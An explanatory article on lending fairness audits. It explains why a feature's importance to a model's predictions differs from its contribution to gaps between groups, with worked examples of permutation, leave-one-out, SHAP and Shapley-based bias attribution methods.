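# Feature importance and contribution to group bias: why they are different properties of a model's inputs, and what follows for audits

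## Two questions an auditor can ask about a model's inputs

Feature importance is how much a predictive model's predictions or accuracy depend on an input, across all the people it scores. Contribution to group bias is how much of a difference in outcomes between groups, such as men and women, comes from that input. Fairness auditors often have a measurement of the first property but need to know the second. Lending is a natural place to study this problem because US lenders have scored applicants by formula for decades, and the law has forbidden them to discriminate for nearly fifty years.

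### A lender's model

A model is a rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay. It gathers records of past borrowers, each containing facts from the application (income, existing debt, years of credit history, postcode) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Each application fact is a feature, and the recorded outcome is the label. Training typically starts with an arbitrary rule, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the rule to reduce the errors, repeating until further adjustments make little difference. In the simplest case, the rule is a weighted sum of the features, and training sets the weights. The trained model then scores each new applicant, and the lender approves everyone whose score clears a cutoff.

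In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, settled an investigation of Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. Earnest's early model for refinancing loans was a scorecard for which people at the company picked both the features and the weights. One feature was the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan default associated with the applicant's college. The Office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its decisions on refinancing. The label in such a model is somebody's past decision, so repayment affects the label only through that decision. Earnest denies the allegations.

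Even repayment labels are incomplete, because a lender does not normally learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Atif and Giudici (2026) note in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* that lenders therefore often build a model from accepted applicants and then apply it to all applicants.

A protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, such as race, sex or age. It need not be a feature of the model. US lenders, for example, keep race and sex out of their credit models, so any record of them is in a separate file that only the auditor opens.

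### Why leaving out race does not hide it

Few researchers trust the practice of deleting the protected attribute from the data to keep a model from using it, which is called blindness or unawareness. As Tschantz (2022) explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, machine learning can still recreate the attribute from the remaining data.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives postcode, surname and occupation as examples. Sharma works for the lending platform Upstart, which has a commercial interest in methods for detecting proxies. Some proxies are very direct. A widely used set of US census records, which researchers use to practise predicting income, has a column for family relationship in which one possible entry is "husband", and that column remains when the column for sex is deleted.

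Other inputs contribute to group bias because they affect a larger share of one group than another. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. In one postcode live 30 of the applicants from A and 70 of those from B. Suppose also that past borrowers in this postcode defaulted more often than their incomes and debts would suggest. Training will then produce a penalty for living there, say 40 points off the score. The penalty applies to 35% of group B and less than 4% of group A, even though the data doesn't record anyone's group.

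A model's inputs can contribute to group bias without anyone intending it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term "redundant encodings" for ways of predicting a protected attribute from other features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) notes that such encodings can do harm even when no one knows they exist. It connects them with redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to certain neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color. A trained model can draw much the same lines from repayment records, without anyone marking them on a map.

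Removing proxies one feature at a time also has limits. Sharma, following earlier legal scholarship, distinguishes a simple proxy, which is a single feature, from a complex proxy, which is a set of features that reveal the group only in combination, so each feature in the set can pass a test by itself. Some proxies also have legitimate uses. Income, credit score and debt all correlate with race in the United States, as *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) observes, and lenders routinely use them to predict whether an applicant can repay. A lender that removed every feature correlated with race would have little information left for that prediction.

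### Group gaps

A group gap is the difference between two groups in a chosen outcome of the model, such as the mean score. In the postcode example, the penalty lowers the mean by 14 points in group B and by 1.5 points in group A, so it contributes 12.5 points to the gap between the means. Auditors more often look at decisions, for which two measures are the most common.

The statistical parity gap, which many authors discuss under the name of demographic parity, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Suppose that the lender now receives 1,000 applications from each group:

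- Approval rates: 600 of 1,000 in group A (60%), 450 of 1,000 in group B (45%).
- Statistical parity gap: 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among only those people who deserve the favourable decision by the recorded label. For a lender, these are the people who repay. The measure comes from Hardt and colleagues, who wanted a standard that a perfectly accurate model could always meet. Suppose 800 of the applicants in group A are repayers and 600 of those in group B:

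- Approval rates among repayers: 560 of 800 in group A (70%), 390 of 600 in group B (65%).
- Equal opportunity gap: 70 − 65 = 5 percentage points.

Both figures describe the same decisions, but the larger one mostly reflects the difference in repayment rates. If 80% of group B had been repayers, as in group A, and the lender had still approved 65% of that group's repayers and 15% of its defaulters, the statistical parity gap would have shrunk to 5 points. One gap can even be zero while the other is large. Google's glossary of fairness terms gives the example of a university that admits exactly half of the qualified applicants from each of two groups, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. Yet the university admits 48% of one group and 14% of the other, because 90% of applicants are qualified in the first group and 10% in the second.

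Both measures have weaknesses. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could close a statistical parity gap by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. The equal opportunity gap depends on who repays, which a lender doesn't know for the applicants it refused. A real lender would have to estimate the counts of 800 and 600 repayers given above. Both gaps also depend on the cutoff, so a lender can change either one by raising the cutoff, without changing any scores.

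### Who audits, and with what

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this work, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in US finance. Every interviewee at an institution subject to the fair lending laws described a dedicated team that checks for discrimination. These teams typically start by checking the features for protected attributes and obvious proxies, and one former regulator described "green and yellow and red lists for variables". For the riskiest models, they then compare outcomes between groups, often as a ratio of approval rates. For the lender above, that ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US legal writing often uses as a rule of thumb.

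Much of this work happens because of regulators, and several interviewees said their firms would not do it at all without fear of an examination. That pressure has since weakened at the federal level. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its lending regulation, and on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002* it takes the view that the underlying statute creates no liability for unequal effects as such. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the statute as creating that liability. States also have their own rules, and American Banker, in *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the strict ones.

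Outside reviewers, such as academics and consultants, tend to have the least access. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which deals with systems that rank people, describes an auditor who typically has the input features and the final ranking but not the scoring logic or the training data.

An auditor usually has a chart that ranks the features by importance and a table of outcomes by group, with approval rates and perhaps error rates. Neither shows how much each feature contributes to the differences between groups. The chart doesn't include groups, and the measures in the table, like the two gaps above, depend only on the decisions, the labels and the protected attribute, so an auditor can compute them without knowing what the inputs were.

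### The two questions

An auditor with this file can ask which features the model relies on and which features produce the group gap. Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) argued in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* for keeping these questions separate, and the Massachusetts case shows that a regulator may care about the difference. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office faulted Earnest for not testing its models for unequal outcomes and, separately, for not testing how particular inputs affected those outcomes. It alleged that one input, the cohort default rate, made worse outcomes more likely for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million and, according to the Attorney General's Office, agreed to stop using that input.

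An importance chart could not have settled that allegation, because two situations with identical charts can have very different group gaps. Suppose a model does not use race, but an auditor's file lists each applicant's race. If the auditor shuffles the race column at random among the applicants and changes nothing else, the importance chart stays exactly the same, since race played no part in computing it. The group gap nearly disappears, because the groups are now random collections of people. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the chart which of the two situations is the real one.

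People still offer an importance chart in answer to the question about bias, mostly for practical reasons. Standard machine-learning software produces one in a line or two of code. Methods for measuring a feature's influence on bias are newer and scarcer. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) describes importance for accuracy as well established and measures of influence on bias as rare. Both questions are also answered with an ordered list of features, which probably makes the substitution easier. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of a model that predicts credit default, reports that demographic features outranked every financial one by importance. This striking result shows what the model relies on, but not which group it disadvantages or by how much. The study went on to compare the features'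 effects between the sexes.

The most basic reason is that lenders often lack the data to trace a group gap to its sources. An importance chart requires only the model, the features and sometimes the labels, but tracing a gap also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Mortgage applicants may state their race, but for other loans lenders generally estimate it from surname and address. Many lenders also keep whatever protected data they have away from the people who build the models, for fear that race will influence the models. One engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model fails its group test under this arrangement, the developers are told to change it but may not see the analysis, so they don't know what to change. The importance chart is then the only ranking of features they have.

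## What feature importance measures

The bars on an importance chart usually come from a permutation test, a leave-one-out test or an average of SHAP values. The two tests measure changes in a model's accuracy, while SHAP values measure changes in its predictions.

### The permutation test

Both tests need a loss, which is a number for how wrong a model's predictions are. A common choice is squared loss: take the difference between each person's prediction and label, square it, and average over people. To find the permutation importance of income, an auditor would:

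1. Run the trained model on people with known labels, preferably people outside the training data, and record the loss.
2. Shuffle the income column, so that each person gets someone else's income and keeps everything else.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and record the loss again.
4. Subtract:

permutation importance = loss after shuffling − loss before shuffling

If the loss rises from 0.15 to 0.21, the importance of income is 0.06. Each shuffle is random, so analysts repeat it and average the results. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), for example, used 30 shuffles per feature. Some researchers divide the losses instead of subtracting them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) do this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, so a value of 2 means the loss doubles.

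The test takes little compute because it needs no retraining. Its main weakness is that shuffling a feature also breaks its link to all the other features, as Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) explain in *xplainfi*. Some altered records will combine a student's income with a surgeon's debts, and the model's errors on such records are a poor guide to its behaviour on real applicants. A conditional version avoids this by drawing each replacement income from values that are plausible given the person's other features.

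### The leave-one-out test

Here the auditor deletes the income column, trains a new model by the same procedure, and compares the two models' losses on the same people:

leave-one-out importance = loss of the model trained without the feature − loss of the full model

If the new model's loss is 0.16, the importance of income is only 0.01, because the new model has learned to get most of the same information from debts and occupation. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed this test under the name leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO).

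Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend a slightly modified version of this test over measures based on Shapley values, partly because its score has a plain meaning as the extra prediction error from doing without the feature. They also warn that people can misread a score near zero. A feature can have a large weight in the model and still score near zero if other features carry the same information, and if two useful features are perfect copies of each other, both score zero.

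### SHAP values

A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between a model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based these shares on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

The calculation starts from the average prediction, as if nothing were known about the person, and then reveals the person's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its turn comes. That change can depend on which features came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. For feature i of a model with n features:

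φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

A model with two features is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a lender's score starts at 600, with 60 points added for a high income, 20 for a long credit history, and a further 40 for having both. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have a long history, and the two are unrelated. The four possible scores are 600, 620, 660 and 720, so the average is 650. An applicant with both advantages scores 720, and SHAP has 70 points to divide:

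- Income first: applicants with a high income average 690, so income gets 40 points. Adding the long history raises the score to 720, so history gets 30.
- History first: applicants with a long history average 670, so history gets 20 points. Adding the high income raises the score to 720, so income gets 50.
- Average of the two orders: income gets 45 and history gets 25, which add up to 70.

With two features, S in the formula is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has weight 1/2. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so most software estimates the values from a sample of them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives a fast way to compute the values exactly for models built from decision trees.

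### From personal values to a ranking

The same steps give SHAP values for the other three kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long history | 720 | +45 | +25 |
| High income, short history | 660 | +35 | −25 |
| Low income, long history | 620 | −45 | +15 |
| Low income, short history | 600 | −35 | −15 |
| Average absolute size | | 40 | 20 |

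The average of each column is zero because the gains and losses cancel. Software therefore averages the absolute values, which puts income first with 40 points and history second with 20. The standard SHAP bar chart shows these averages.

Dropping the signs discards the direction of the effect. A bar of 40 points would look the same if the lender penalised high incomes instead of rewarding them. Lundberg and colleagues recommend a chart with one dot for each person instead. In their mortality model, built on records of 14,407 Americans, the dots show that being male raises the predicted risk. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports the average absolute SHAP value together with the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values, which shows the direction.

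The average also discards who the people are. Take the postcode with the 40-point penalty, where 100 of 1,000 applicants live. For a feature that simply adds or subtracts points, the SHAP value is the person's adjustment minus the average adjustment. The average here is −4, so each resident has a SHAP value of −36 and everyone else has +4. The average absolute size is 7.2 points:

(100 × 36 + 900 × 4) / 1,000 = 7.2

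The penalty added 12.5 points to the gap between the groups' mean scores when 30 of the residents were among group A's 800 applicants and 70 were among group B's 200. If 80 of the residents came from A and 20 from B, the penalty would lower both means by 4 points and leave the gap unchanged. The bar would be 7.2 points long in both cases. A feature that changed every applicant's score by 7.2 points would have a bar of the same length, which is why Lundberg and colleagues caution that a feature with a short bar can still matter a great deal to a few people.

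### Reliance and predictive value

A model relies on a feature if its predictions change when the feature's value changes. A feature has predictive value if the model's accuracy falls without it. The two usually occur together, but a model can rely on a feature that has no predictive value.

Suppose a lender trains a model on too few records, and the model picks up a chance pattern: it adds 30 points when the application number is even and subtracts 30 when it is odd. Application numbers have nothing to do with repayment. An auditor who checks the model on new applicants would find:

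- **SHAP:** the number moves every score by 30 points, so its average absolute SHAP value is 30.
- **Permutation test:** shuffling replaces one meaningless adjustment with another, so the loss stays about the same and the importance is about zero.
- **Leave-one-out test:** a model trained without the number makes slightly smaller errors, so the importance is slightly negative.

SHAP values reflect this reliance because their calculation does not use the labels. A feature can therefore move predictions away from the correct label and still have a large SHAP value.

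The permutation test is harder to classify, because it can also give a high score to a feature with no predictive value. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, describe a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the label is unrelated to both. The two terms always cancel, so the model predicts zero for everyone, and its squared loss is 1. Shuffling x₁ stops the terms from cancelling and raises the loss to 3, so x₁ has a permutation importance of 2, although no model could use it to predict the label. Something similar happened when Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on simulated data. The model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₂ was nearly a copy of x₁ and neither was related to the label.

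Reliance is the more relevant property for questions about bias. A group gap in scores or approvals is a difference in the model's outputs, so a feature can widen the gap without making any prediction more accurate.

### Why the rankings disagree

These differences appear in ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, such as temperature and day of the week. The permutation and leave-one-out tests both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began among the top six features, but in different positions.

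One reason importance measures disagree is that features overlap. Burk and colleagues simulated data in which the label is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. Another feature, x₂, has no effect on the label but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. x₁ was 3.7 times as important as x₃ by the permutation test but only 1.5 times as important by the leave-one-out test, because the retrained model could partly reconstruct x₁ from x₂.

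A stronger correlation would reverse the order. Suppose that every feature has a variance of 1, that x₃ is unrelated to the others, and that the model has learned the weights 2 and 1 exactly. Under squared loss, shuffling a feature with weight w adds 2w² to the loss. Leaving it out adds w²(1 − r²), where r is its correlation with the one feature that can stand in for it. If r is 0.9 for x₁ and x₂, and the features follow a bell curve, the scores are:

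| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 |

The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. The leave-one-out test now ranks x₃ first, while the other two measures rank x₁ first.

Rankings can also differ when no features overlap, because squared loss gives extra weight to large errors. For example, another feature might add 8 points for half of applicants and subtract 8 for the rest. SHAP ranks the postcode penalty below this feature, at 7.2 points against 8. If both adjustments match real differences in the label, the permutation test ranks the postcode higher, at 288 against 128, because its effect is concentrated on fewer people.

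SHAP values come in more than one version. The table above assumes that the software fills in unknown features with values from the whole population. Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead uses values from people who match on the features already known, which can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model's prediction is simply x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with x₁. Knowing x₂ alone shifts the expected prediction by 0.6x₂, but once x₁ is known, x₂ adds nothing. The SHAP value of x₂ is the average of 0.6x₂ and 0, which is 0.3x₂. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, found the same effect in SAGE. That method, from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies the Shapley formula to a model's loss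 instead of its predictions. An auditor who finds a proxy high on a Shapley chart should therefore check which version the software used before concluding that the model relies on the proxy.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the leave-one-out test involves a second model. A common view is that retraining makes the test about the training procedure rather than one particular model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this as a practical point, but they prove that, for ideal models and squared loss, the leave-one-out score is exactly half the conditional permutation score, and they conclude that the two methods measure the same thing. This is a good argument for a scientist who wants to use a model to learn about the world. A fairness auditor, however, usually has to judge one model that has already scored real people. Fisher and colleagues show that equally accurate models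 can depend on quite different features, so a retrained model is only indirect evidence about the one under audit.

### No measure uses the protected attribute

None of the three calculations sorts people by the protected attribute, so none can report a group gap.

Even when race or sex is a feature, importance measures treat it like any other column and do not compare groups. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in it. The average scores of Black and White defendants could still be far apart, because that finding concerns only what the scores depend on. To measure a feature's effect on such a gap, Little and colleagues kept the steps of shuffling and retraining but replaced the loss with a measure of bias, which requires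 each person's group as an input.

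## How a feature's contribution to a group gap is measured

A feature's contribution to a group gap is positive if the feature widens the gap and negative if it narrows it. Most methods for measuring it take an importance test and replace the loss or the prediction with the group gap. In the formulas below, the gap is group A's outcome minus group B's, where A is the group with the better outcomes.

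### Shuffling the feature

The counterpart of the permutation test comes from Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. The auditor records the gap in approval rates, shuffles one feature across all applicants, runs the same model again and subtracts:

contribution = gap before shuffling − gap after shuffling

If shuffling postcodes reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to 9, postcode contributes 6 points. If shuffling the length of credit history raises the gap to 17, credit history contributes −2 points, because the model's use of it was reducing the gap.

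Datta and colleagues illustrate the idea with a moving company that uses a model to hire. Lifting ability and sex both correlate with the model's decisions, since the men who apply can lift more on average. The model approves 20% of the women, and still does when an analyst replaces each woman's recorded sex with a random value. It approves more of them when the analyst randomises lifting ability instead. The model must therefore be using lifting ability and not sex, which a correlation could not have shown. The difference matters legally because US employers can sometimes defend a requirement as a business necessity.

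The method works only if the auditor can run the model on altered records. Like the permutation test, it creates some combinations of features that no real applicant has. A smaller problem is that Datta and colleagues use the absolute size of each gap. If shuffling turned a 5-point gap in favour of group A into a 5-point gap in favour of group B, their formula would give a contribution of zero. Keeping the sign of the gap avoids this. The charts in their paper reverse the sign of the formula, so a negative bar marks a feature that widens the gap.

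### Retraining the model

Little and colleagues propose two scores that compare separately trained models:

permutation score = bias of a model trained with the feature shuffled − bias of the original model

occlusion score = bias of a model trained without the feature − bias of the original model

"Bias" here can be any measure of a group gap. The score has the opposite sign to the contribution used so far. If the gap falls from 15 points to 11 when the feature is absent, the score is −4 and the contribution is +4. A negative score means the feature harms fairness.

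The occlusion score is the leave-one-out test applied to the group gap instead of the loss. The permutation score differs from Datta and colleagues' measure because the new model trains on the shuffled column. With enough data, the model should learn to ignore that column, so the occlusion and permutation scores should nearly agree. With few records, it may pick up chance patterns in the shuffled values, and Little and colleagues consider occlusion the safer choice.

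A test of both scores used simulated data with 1,000 people and ten features. Five of the features affected the label, and two of those five also had different averages in the two groups. Both scores were strongly negative for those two features, as they should have been.

Retraining once per feature takes a lot of computation, so Little and colleagues also offer a shortcut. They train thousands of small models, each on a random sample of people and features, and compare the average bias of the models trained without a given feature with the average bias of all the models.

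Both scores rely on the retrained model being a fair guide to the original one. If another feature carries the same information about group membership, the retrained model can use that feature instead, and the gap may hardly change. Little and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for the permutation score. They also write that Datta and colleagues did not compute changes in bias, but the formula in the 2016 paper does.

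### Splitting the gap with SHAP values

A set of SHAP values already contains a breakdown of the gap in mean scores. The auditor only has to average each feature's values within each group, keeping the signs:

contribution of feature i = mean SHAP value of i in group A − mean SHAP value of i in group B

Each person's SHAP values add up to that person's score minus the average score, so the features' contributions add up exactly to the gap between the groups' mean scores.

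The postcode with the 40-point penalty shows the calculation. Its residents have a SHAP value of −36 and everyone else has +4. With 30 residents among group A's 800 applicants and 70 among group B's 200:

- Mean in group A: (30 × −36 + 770 × 4) / 800 = 2.5
- Mean in group B: (70 × −36 + 130 × 4) / 200 = −10
- Contribution: 2.5 − (−10) = 12.5 points

With 80 residents from A and 20 from B, both means would be zero, so the contribution would be zero too, but the importance bar would be the same length.

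The documentation of the SHAP software explains this method in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, with a series of simulated lending cases. Each case has 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Women and men are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk must come from an error in the data or the model. The model's features are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. The cases differ in the errors that the simulation introduces:

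| Case | Change to the data | Gap in predicted risk | Where the split places it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None of note | Nowhere |
| B | Under-reporting of women's incomes | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| C | Under-reporting of women's late payments | Women look safer | Late payments |
| D | Under-reporting of women's defaults | None of note | Nowhere |
| E | As D, plus a shopping score that correlates with sex | Women look safer | Shopping score |
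| F | As E, plus under-reporting of women's job histories | None of note | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | As F, plus sex as a feature | Larger than in F | Sex and job history |

Case F is the best argument for splitting a gap by feature. An auditor who looked only at the total would find nothing wrong, although two errors distort individual women's scores. Women who score low on the shopping feature, for example, lose points for their incomplete job histories and gain nothing to offset the loss.

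Cases D and E show that a feature can contribute to the gap without being faulty. The labels are wrong in both cases, but in D the model has no feature that would let it learn the error. In E, the model uses an accurate shopping score to reproduce the error. Adding sex in G helps separate the two problems, because the part of the gap that came from the labels moves to the sex column while the part from job history stays where it was.

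The split cannot distinguish a reporting error from a real difference. In case B, reported income would get the same contribution if women really earned less. The SHAP article points out that a lender can correct a reporting error, which makes the model both more accurate and less unequal, but faces a harder choice if the difference in income is real. The split also has the weaknesses of the SHAP version used to compute it, so some versions can assign part of the gap to a feature the model never uses.

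### Dividing the gap itself

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, treat the gap as the payout that the Shapley formula divides among the features:

contribution of feature i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ gap(S ∪ {i}) − gap(S) ]

Here gap(S) is the gap between groups when the model receives people's real values for the features in S and values from randomly chosen people for the rest. It is zero when S is empty and equals the model's actual gap when S contains every feature.

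For the gap in mean predictions, this gives the same numbers as the SHAP split if both use the same kind of SHAP value and the same model output. The only difference is whether the auditor averages first over people or over orders, which does not affect the result.

Shuffling a single feature can miss part of its contribution to the gap. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a high income and a long credit history. All 800 applicants in group A have both, and none of the 200 in group B has either, so the gap is 100 percentage points. After income is shuffled, 80% of group A still has a high income and is approved, while nobody in group B is. The gap falls to 80 points, so income contributes 20. Credit history also contributes 20 when shuffled alone, so 60 points remain unexplained. In the Shapley calculation, income moves the gap from 0 to 80 when it comes first and from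 80 to 100 when it comes second. Its contribution is the average of those two changes, 50 points, and credit history contributes the other 50. Datta and colleagues recommend Shapley averaging because shuffling one feature often changes nothing when several features act together.

Begley and colleagues use predicted probabilities, so the feature contributions add up to the gap in approval rates only if the lender approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability. A lender with a fixed cutoff should use the yes-or-no decision instead, as in the example. The method also extends to other criteria, such as equal opportunity, for which the calculation includes only people who deserve approval according to the recorded label.

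Because the contributions must add up to the gap, a developer cannot hide the gap by making one feature's contribution look small. Begley and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts income from census records. When they retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex, the contribution of sex fell to zero. But the contributions of marital status and family relationship rose, and the gap in mean predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The old and new models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of the people in the test data.

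### Effects that cancel within one feature

All the measures so far give each feature a single number, which can hide effects in opposite directions. Suppose a feature raises the scores of half of group A by 10 points and lowers the rest by 10, and does the same in group B but by 30 points. Its mean effect is zero in both groups, so the SHAP split attributes none of the gap to it. Yet the feature may lead a lender with a high cutoff to approve more of group B, and one with a low cutoff to approve fewer.

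Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, designed a measure that detects this. The auditor sorts each group's SHAP values for the feature from lowest to highest and compares the two groups at the same rank. In the example, group A is ahead by 20 points throughout the bottom half, and group B is ahead by 20 throughout the top half. The measure then has four parts:

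- **Positive part:** A's lead, averaged over all ranks, with zero wherever B is ahead. Here it is 10.
- **Negative part:** B's lead, averaged in the same way. Here it is also 10.
- **Total:** the sum of the two, 20.
- **Net:** the positive part minus the negative part, 0.

The total is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values, which is the smallest average distance the values in one set would have to move to match the other. The net value always equals the difference in means, so it gives the same result as the SHAP split. If the model as a whole favours group A, the positive part shows where the feature pushes towards a wider gap and the negative part shows where it pushes towards a narrower one.

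Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover Financial Services, chose this distance because compliance staff often review a score before anyone has settled on a cutoff. For a score between 0 and 1, the distance between the two groups' scores equals the size of the statistical parity gap, averaged over all possible cutoffs.

A drawback is that the features' contributions do not generally add up to the distance for the whole model. In one simulation by Miroshnikov and colleagues, two features each had a total contribution of about 0.17, but they favoured opposite groups and the model's gap was zero. In another, each feature had a net contribution of zero because the groups differed only in the spread of their values. Both features helped and hurt the protected group at the same ends of the scale, so together they increased the model's distance. Miroshnikov and colleagues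 offer a Shapley version for auditors who need the contributions to add up. They also separate the effect of missing answers from that of recorded ones, which is useful when one group leaves an optional income question blank more often.

### When the auditor cannot run the model

An outside reviewer may have only the applicants' features, their groups and the final decisions. Sometimes there is no complete model to run, for example when an admissions committee adds its own judgement to a score. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) propose a measure for these cases in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*.

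They measure disparity in bits, as the information that a decision carries about a person's group. For two groups of equal size, this is 0 if decisions are unrelated to group and 1 if they reveal it completely. The next step is to find how much of that information is also present in a set of features S, which they call redundant information. Shapley averaging then divides it among the features:

potential contribution of feature i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ redundant(S ∪ {i}) − redundant(S) ]

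A feature's potential contribution can differ from its actual effect on decisions. Suppose two course scores are always identical and reflect both ability and group, and a college decides by the first score alone. The decisions carry half a bit of information about group. A test that alters the inputs attributes all of it to the first score. The potential contribution is a quarter of a bit for each score, because the data look the same whichever score the college uses.

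That result can be a useful warning, because if the college dropped the first score and retrained its model, the second could produce the same disparity. But the measure is only suggestive evidence of what the existing model does.

Potential contributions also cannot show that a feature narrows a gap, because they are never negative. Dutta and colleagues describe a college that admits the high scorers of one group and the low scorers of the other. Equal shares of both groups get in, so the total disparity is zero. Measured by altering the inputs, the contribution of group membership is half a bit and that of the score is minus half a bit, but both potential contributions are zero. Potential contributions can, however, help identify a gap that comes from outside the recorded features. If they add up to less than the total disparity, the shortfall may come from the committee's own judgement.

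### Separate effects on each group

A contribution of 6 points does not show whether a feature helps group A, hurts group B or does some of both. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, published in March 2026, calculate a feature's contribution to each group's outcome first and then subtract:

contribution to the gap = contribution to group A's outcome − contribution to group B's outcome

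The separate figures for men and women can change what a lender should do. If income raises approval rates for both groups but raises them more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If another feature raises men's approval rate and lowers women's, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering men's rate and raising women's.

The paper also adds a significance test for each contribution. On the hardware used, the test took about 8 minutes, compared with well over an hour for the usual method of resampling the data many times. The paper also considers substitutes for the Shapley formula that need less computation. One of them, the Equal Surplus value, gives each feature the amount it achieves alone plus an equal share of whatever is left over. For 20 features, it requires evaluating about 20 sets instead of more than a million.

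Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied these tools to a model that predicts high incomes from four features in census records. Among people who did have high incomes, the model identified men more often than women, by about 24 percentage points. Converted to percentage points, the Shapley contributions to this gap were:

| Feature | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 |
| Weekly hours worked | +14.0 |
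| Years of education | +3.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Marital status | −14.8 |

Marital status improved the figures for both sexes, but more than twice as much for women. It therefore narrowed the gap, and the paper predicts that removing it would widen the gap. The abstract nevertheless lists marital status with age and working hours as features that "generate gender unfairness". The test behind that list detects only whether a feature affects the two groups differently, so a reader has to check the sign of the difference to see whether the feature widens or narrows the gap.

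A feature's measured contribution also depends on the formula. Education's contribution changes from positive to negative under the Equal Surplus value, although it is not significant in either case. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compute five such values and count a feature as a source of unfairness only if the difference is significant for at least three of them.

### Differences in importance between subgroups

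Calculating a feature's importance separately for each group does not necessarily measure its contribution to the gap. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) studies group-specific importance using the feature importance disparity, which is the absolute difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and its importance in the whole data set.

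The two quantities can differ completely if importance means the average absolute SHAP value:

- The feature that moved scores by 10 points in group A and 30 in group B is three times as important in B, but contributes nothing to the gap in mean scores.
- A feature that adds 10 points for everyone in A and subtracts 10 from everyone in B is equally important in both groups, but contributes 20 points to the gap.

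If the auditor averages signed SHAP values instead, the disparity equals the size of the contribution multiplied by the other group's share of the population. For the postcode, group B's mean of −10 differs from the overall mean of 0 by 10 points, which is the contribution of 12.5 multiplied by the other group's 80% share. The disparity still does not show which group the feature favours.

Chang and colleagues use the measure to find places where the data may be faulty. In an example they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, bright students in a majority group go into finance while bright students in a minority group go into mathematics. A model that selects finance students will miss the bright minority students, and the difference in how well each subject predicts ability is a clue to the problem.

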